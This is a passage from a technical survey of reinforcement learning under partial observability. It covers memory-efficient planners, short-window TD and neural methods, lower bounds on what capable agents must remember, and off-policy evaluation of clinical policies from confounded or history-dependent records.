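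| ρ-decodable | The last log(H/ε)/ρ steps, and the weights | (AOSH/ε)^(log(H/ε)/ρ) | No efficient guarantee |

Since every γ-observable sensor is decodable with ρ = γ²/9, the last row gives a second quasi-polynomial planner for observable problems. Its exponent grows as 1/γ² instead of 1/γ⁴, but its base is larger. The method also covers sensors that satisfy observability in the ‖·‖₂ norm, where beliefs may take a number of steps proportional to S to merge. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for that case, and Dobson and colleagues extended it to all decodable sensors.

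If H, S, A and O are at most n, and ε and the constant ρ or γ are fixed, both planners use a memory of order (log n)² bits. For n = 1,000 that is about 100 bits, ignoring constants, while a full history takes about 20,000 bits. Dobson and colleagues leave open whether fewer bits would be enough.

### Standard algorithms on short windows

Many researchers feed a window of the last few observations and actions to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) analyses one such method for tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards count for less. The method first uses temporal-difference (TD) learning to estimate the long-run value of each action in each window, moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next window. It then shifts the policy towards the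 actions with higher estimates, and repeats both steps.

The windows form only an approximate decision problem, because what happened before a window still has some influence on what happens next. Anjarlekar and colleagues control this influence by assuming that every update, whatever the action and observation, multiplies the distance between any two beliefs by at most some λ < 1. This assumption is much stronger than contraction on average. It fails for the medical test if the patient's condition never changes, because no result will bring the beliefs of a clinician certain of disease and one certain of health closer together. The paper also gives a quick check based on how much the rows of the probability tables overlap, but the check is unreliable as printed, because this example passes it.

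With λ = 1/2, a window of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best value in the window problem differs from the true best value by at most 0.19, out of a possible 10. Each further step roughly halves the difference. Over T steps, the regret bound is

T × (feature error + window error) + a term of order T^(3/4) log T.

The feature error comes from representing values as weighted sums of given features, which may not fit those values exactly. The window error shrinks as λ^ℓ, where ℓ is the window's length. Neither error shrinks with more data, so the average loss levels off above zero unless the features are perfect and the window keeps growing. This regret also uses the value that the window problem assigns to each policy, which may differ slightly from the policy's actual value.

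Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, replace the features with a neural network. They need only that any two histories with the same last ℓ steps lead to beliefs within λ^ℓ of each other. In a simplified form of their result, the network's mean squared error is at most of order

w^(−1/6) + w^(−4/p) + k^(−1/2) + λ^ℓ,

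up to logarithms, where w is the network's width, p the number of inputs and k the number of training steps per policy. The first two terms come from the network, the third from limited data and the last from the window.

Over N steps in total, regret then grows as N^(5/6), so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many steps. The window only has to grow with log N, and must be seven steps long when N is a million and λ = 1/2. But the width must be at least N², which for a million steps means 10¹² units per layer. The learner's policies must also visit often enough the situations that matter to the best window policy. The theorem therefore shows that a neural network can achieve sublinear regret, but the network it requires is too large to build.

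Huang and colleagues tested the method on CheeseMaze, a maze with 11 squares and seven observations. The cheese lies at the end of the middle one of three short corridors that look alike. An agent that has just moved down into a corridor can tell which one it is in from its last two observations, but not from the latest alone. With a window of one step, the method and two standard alternatives, Q-learning and actor-critic, all performed poorly. With two steps, the method was more stable than Q-learning and converged earlier than actor-critic. Extending the window from two steps to four raised the number of possible windows from 784 to 614,656 but improved the results little.

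The maze probably doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because two histories with the same window can leave the agent certain of different positions. The two other corridors end in squares that look the same. If pushing against a wall leaves the agent in place, it can push for ℓ steps in either square and see the same thing. Good results with short windows in this maze show that the agent can avoid such histories, even if beliefs don't always merge.

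### What an agent can't afford to forget

These methods show that a certain memory is enough for a good policy. Conversely, Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent that does well on suitable tasks must remember certain things. Each task specifies a sequence of actions and a future event, such as "the next test is positive", and the agent bets for or against the event. Regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that the agent loses, averaged over histories and tasks. The agent may act randomly and need not be optimal.

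The two patients described earlier both have a positive latest result, but one has an 88% chance of disease and the other, whose earlier result was negative, has a 16% chance. The next test will be positive with probability 71% for the first and 22% for the second. A clinic that remembers only the latest result has to bet the same way on both. Its best option is to bet on a negative result each time, which gives an average regret of 30%. A clinic with lower regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two patients.

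In general, suppose that a share s of the evaluation consists of pairs of histories that the agent's memory doesn't distinguish, together with a bet that succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + g after one history and at most 1/2 − g after the other. Nayebi proves that the average regret is at least

s × 2g ÷ (1 + 2g).

The bound is zero if the evaluation contains no such pairs, so the bound depends on which bets are chosen. We learn little from bets close to a coin flip, because a wrong choice loses almost nothing.

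Low regret doesn't require the memory to contain exact probabilities either. Nayebi constructs two POMDPs with four latent states in which the best bets after a certain history are always the same, although the probabilities differ. To find the best bet, the agent only has to know whether an event is more likely than not. If it can instead choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, its choices across many lotteries reveal the probability. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced and an average regret of 1%, the typical error in the inferred probability is at most 0.15.

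Maximizing an ordinary reward may require less memory than these bets do. If treatment is worthwhile above a 10% chance of disease, the clinic should treat both patients, so it loses nothing by forgetting the earlier result.

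## Learning from records of past decisions

Most of the learners described so far choose their own actions, but clinicians usually can't try out treatments just to learn from them. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), explains that nobody wants to experiment on patients without evidence that a new strategy may be better than current practice. Clinicians instead have records of what earlier doctors saw and did, and of how their patients fared.

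Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy, the target policy, from records that a different policy, the recording policy, produced. The records need coverage, meaning they must contain enough of what the target policy would do. Gottesman and colleagues trained an algorithm on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Most of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained no evidence against the idea that minimal treatment would work better.

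### What the doctors saw and the record omits

Lu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, point out that a physician's choice may depend on a patient's mood or socioeconomic status, which the record leaves out for privacy reasons. A factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is a confounder. In an invented example, doctors can see whether a patient is severely ill, and they treat severe cases more often.

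| Patients | Treated | Survivors | Untreated | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| 1,000 mild | 200 | 190 (95%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

Treatment helps both groups. If doctors treated everyone, 77.5% would survive, compared with 65% if they treated no one. But a record that omits severity contains only the last row, where treatment appears to lower survival by 13 percentage points. Recording more patients would not correct this, because the estimate would converge to the wrong number. The problem doesn't arise for a learner that chooses its own actions, because its choices can depend only on what it has observed.

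Recording severity may not be enough if the analysis handles it badly. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies learned from the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. One common kind of analysis suggested that the policies improved on the physicians' decisions by 0.010 on a disability score scaled to a range of 1 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted from each outcome what a separate model predicted from the patient's initial condition, the estimated improvement shrank to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). Rhee estimates that the subtraction also removes about a quarter of any real effect, which is too little to account for the drop.

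### Why weighting becomes noisy

If the record contains everything that influenced the doctors, importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate. It multiplies each patient's outcome by

(chance of the recorded actions under the target policy) ÷ (their chance under the recording policy)

and averages the results. The random-action method for exhaustive search is a special case, where the recording policy chooses every action with probability 1/A.

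The ratio is a product with one factor per decision. Suppose the target policy prescribes one definite treatment at each step, and the doctors gave that treatment 80% of the time. The longest sequence in the sepsis data has 20 decisions. Over 20 decisions, only 1.2% of records would match the target policy throughout, and each of them would get a weight of 87. If the doctors agreed with the target policy half the time, about one record in a million would match. In general, when the recording policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/c, the number of records needed can grow as c^H.

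Gottesman and colleagues found that the unweighted averages from such methods varied by many orders of magnitude more than the range of possible values. Rescaling the weights reduced the variation but introduced bias, and the estimates still did not show clearly whether the learned policy was better than the doctors' own policy, random treatment or no treatment. Rhee's stroke data included only two decisions per patient, but weighting still reduced the effective sample size from 44,894 patients to about 94, partly because doctors rarely chose some of the treatments.

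When the state is visible, an estimator can compare how often the two policies reach each state and action, so it need not multiply the factors together. When the state is hidden, the estimator would have to use the whole history instead, and Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, note that the ratios then become exponentially large again. Weighting only the most recent decisions can avoid this if the effects of older ones fade. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) proves that this method's error shrinks at the best possible rate as a single record gets longer, though more slowly than the error of an ordinary average.

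### When a polynomial number of records is enough

*Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2022) uses the observations that follow a decision as a stand-in for the hidden state. Zhang and Jiang's 2024 paper gives conditions under which this approach avoids exponential growth for memoryless target policies, which react only to the latest observation.

Good policies often need the whole history. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, evaluate such policies by maximum likelihood. From a list of N candidate models they keep those that satisfy a revealing condition, select the one that makes the records most likely, and simulate the target policy in it. The guarantee has four requirements:

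- The list contains the true model, and the recording policy is known and used only recorded information.
- After every history, the recording policy gives each action a probability of at least 1/c_a.
- The recorded histories lead to sufficiently varied beliefs. If b is the belief written as a column of probabilities, the average of bbᵀ has a smallest eigenvalue of at least 1/c_b.
- Observations reveal the state, with a constant c_r that is 1 if they identify it exactly and larger if they reveal less. Either the current observation does this alone, or the rest of the record does. In the second case, the recording policy must be memoryless.

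The number of records needed is then at most of order

H⁴ × c_r⁴ × c_a² × c_b² × log(N/δ) ÷ ε².

The simulation is essential. Suppose two target policies differ only after an unbroken run of left turns, and the recording policy turns left or right by coin toss. An estimator that only looks up what each target policy would do in the recorded histories gives the same result for both until that run appears, which takes about 2^H records. Simulating each policy shows the difference immediately.

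Another way to relax the coverage requirement is to treat histories with similar beliefs as one, as in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026). The records then have to cover only groups of beliefs. This avoids exponential growth in some problems, provided that the policy's actions and long-run value change smoothly with the belief.

### Cautious learning from confounded records

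These results exclude confounding, but other measurements can sometimes replace the missing factor. Suppose that every patient in the invented example had two blood tests for severe illness, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and with independent errors. The doctors judged severity directly and ignored the tests. The 1,000 treated patients then divide as follows:

| First test | Second test positive | Second test negative | Survivors |
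|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 514 | 146 | 403 |
| Negative | 146 | 194 | 267 |

Give each patient a score of x if the second test is positive and y if it is negative, and choose x and y so that the scores in each row add up to the survivors:

514x + 146y = 403 and 146x + 194y = 267.

The solution is x = 0.5 and y = 1. These scores average 0.60 among severe patients and 0.95 among mild ones, which are the true survival rates under treatment, even though the calculation never used severity. Of all 2,000 patients, 900 have a positive second test, so treating everyone would save 900 × 0.5 + 1,100 × 1 = 1,550 patients, or 77.5%, which is the correct rate.

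Such a scoring rule is a bridge function. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gave the first evaluation results for POMDPs with a confounding hidden state. Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, introduced bridge functions that also work with large or continuous state spaces. For a memoryless target policy, the previous observation can serve as the first test and the current observation as the second.

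Choosing the best policy is harder than evaluating one, because the highest of many estimates is often high by luck. A learner with fixed records also can't try out a promising policy and discover its mistake, as OMLE can. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, therefore uses pessimism instead of OMLE's optimism. For each policy, it finds all the bridge functions that fit the records and takes the lowest value they give. It then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. A policy with an estimated survival rate of 70%, give or take 3 points, would beat one with 75%, give or take 15.

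With n records, the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most order

H × √(C log N ÷ n),

where log N measures the complexity of the candidate functions and C how poorly the records cover the best policy. Other policies need no coverage. The guarantee assumes that the doctors acted on the current latent state alone and that suitable bridge functions exist. With finitely many states and memoryless policies, they exist if the current and the previous observation each distinguish all mixtures of states. The candidate functions must also be rich enough to include good approximations.

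C can include an exponential factor when policies use the whole history, because the records must then cover combinations of states and histories. In Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Breaking the Order Barrier*, the error bound for evaluating such policies from confounded records contains (OA)^(H/2). With O = 2 observations, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps, this factor is about 33,000, which multiplies the number of records needed for a given error by about a billion. For memoryless policies the factor is only √(OA).

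### Records that reveal the state but lose the evidence

Zhang and Jiang's 2025 paper did not settle whether their model-based approach could handle the case where the recording policy has memory and only the rest of the record reveals the state. They conjectured that this case was intractable, and two papers proved the conjecture in autumn 2026.

In October, Luo and colleagues constructed two environments with four actions and at most four states at each step. The state contains a hidden bit, which two of the actions preserve and the other two reset. The environments differ only in the first step. If the first action is chosen at random from the two that preserve the bit, the bit starts as 1 with probability 1/4 in one environment and 3/4 in the other. The last observation shows the bit, and the reward equals it. The target policy never resets the bit, so its value is 1/4 in the first environment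 and 3/4 in the second.

The recording policy resets the bit with probability 3/4 at every step. One reset action sets the new bit to 1 with probability 90%, the other with probability 10%. The policy stores the label, 0 or 1, of its first action or latest reset, and when it resets again it is twice as likely to choose the action with that label as the other.

This memory makes the states distinguishable. If the latest reset favoured 1, the bit is probably 1 now, and the next reset will probably favour 1 too. A noisy sensor shows the new bit after each reset. A present bit of 1 therefore makes a later reading of 1 more likely, even though the reset erases the present bit. The revealing condition holds with a constant below 245 for every H, and the coverage constants are also bounded.

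However, those later readings contain no information about how the first step set the original bit. After the first reset, both environments produce records with identical probabilities. The original bit reaches the end only if all H − 1 actions before the last step preserve it, which happens with probability 4^(−(H−1)). The KL divergence between the two environments' distributions of records is about 0.65 times that probability.

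At H = 10, an evaluation therefore needs about 260,000 trajectories (complete records of an episode), up to a constant factor. By the explicit version of the theorem, every estimator given 50,000 trajectories is wrong by more than 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two environments. At H = 20, the same holds with 50 billion trajectories. For a closely related family of environments, Luo and colleagues prove that the required number is of order 4^(H−1)/ε² and that importance weighting achieves it, so importance weighting, though noisy, is the best available method there, up to a constant factor.

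Zhang and Jiang's proof for memoryless recording policies does not extend to policies with memory, because it uses one table to predict the future from the state. When the recording policy has memory, this table averages over everything the policy might remember, even though each history determines what it does remember. In one three-step example, the table gives a 39% probability of a final 1 after a history for which the true probability is 30%. Including the memory in the state makes the recording policy memoryless, but in a variant of the problem the revealing constant then grows exponentially.

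In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) had reached the same conclusion in September with three actions and two states, and verified the main proofs in the proof checker Lean. The agent moves along one of two corridors that look alike, and gates send it to a known corridor. The best possible estimator discards every record that includes a gate and counts the rewards in the rest. It needs 43 records for H = 4, 1,110 for H = 12 and 143,982 for H = 24 to be right 90% of the time. Seven episodes of the target policy itself would be enough for any H.

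### Early readings and later calibration

Luo and colleagues address this problem by measuring the bit before a reset can destroy it. If a sensor of known reliability reads the bit right after the first step in a fixed share of episodes, the number of trajectories needed is of order 1/ε², regardless of H.

The difficulty returns if the sensor has an unknown bias. For example, a sensor might show 1 with probability 25% plus the bias when the bit is 0, and 50 percentage points more when the bit is 1. If it shows 1 in 40% of early readings after one of the preserving actions, then in the related family those readings fit two cases equally well: an unbiased sensor with a target value of 0.55, and a sensor with a bias of 5 percentage points and a target value of 0.45. More early readings can't distinguish these cases, and the number of trajectories needed is again of order 4^(H−1)/ε².

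Readings taken after a reset can separate them. They contain nothing about the original bit, but the distribution of the new bit is known. After the reset that produces a 1 in 10% of cases, the sensor shows 1 in 30% of readings if it is unbiased and in 35% if its bias is 5 points. Subtracting the bias makes the early readings usable. If u is the average number of early readings per episode and v the average number of calibration readings, the number of trajectories needed is of order

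1 ÷ (ε² × (4^(−(H−1)) + uv/(u + v))).

With u = v = 0.1 this is at most 20/ε², compared with 262,144/ε² at H = 10 without the extra readings. The dependence on H disappears if u and v both stay above a fixed positive level as episodes get longer. If either is zero, the exponential growth remains.

The calibration works only if the sensor has the same bias in both kinds of reading and the reset probabilities are known. A hospital would also have to plan the readings before collecting its data, since no later measurement can recover a bit that a reset has erased.
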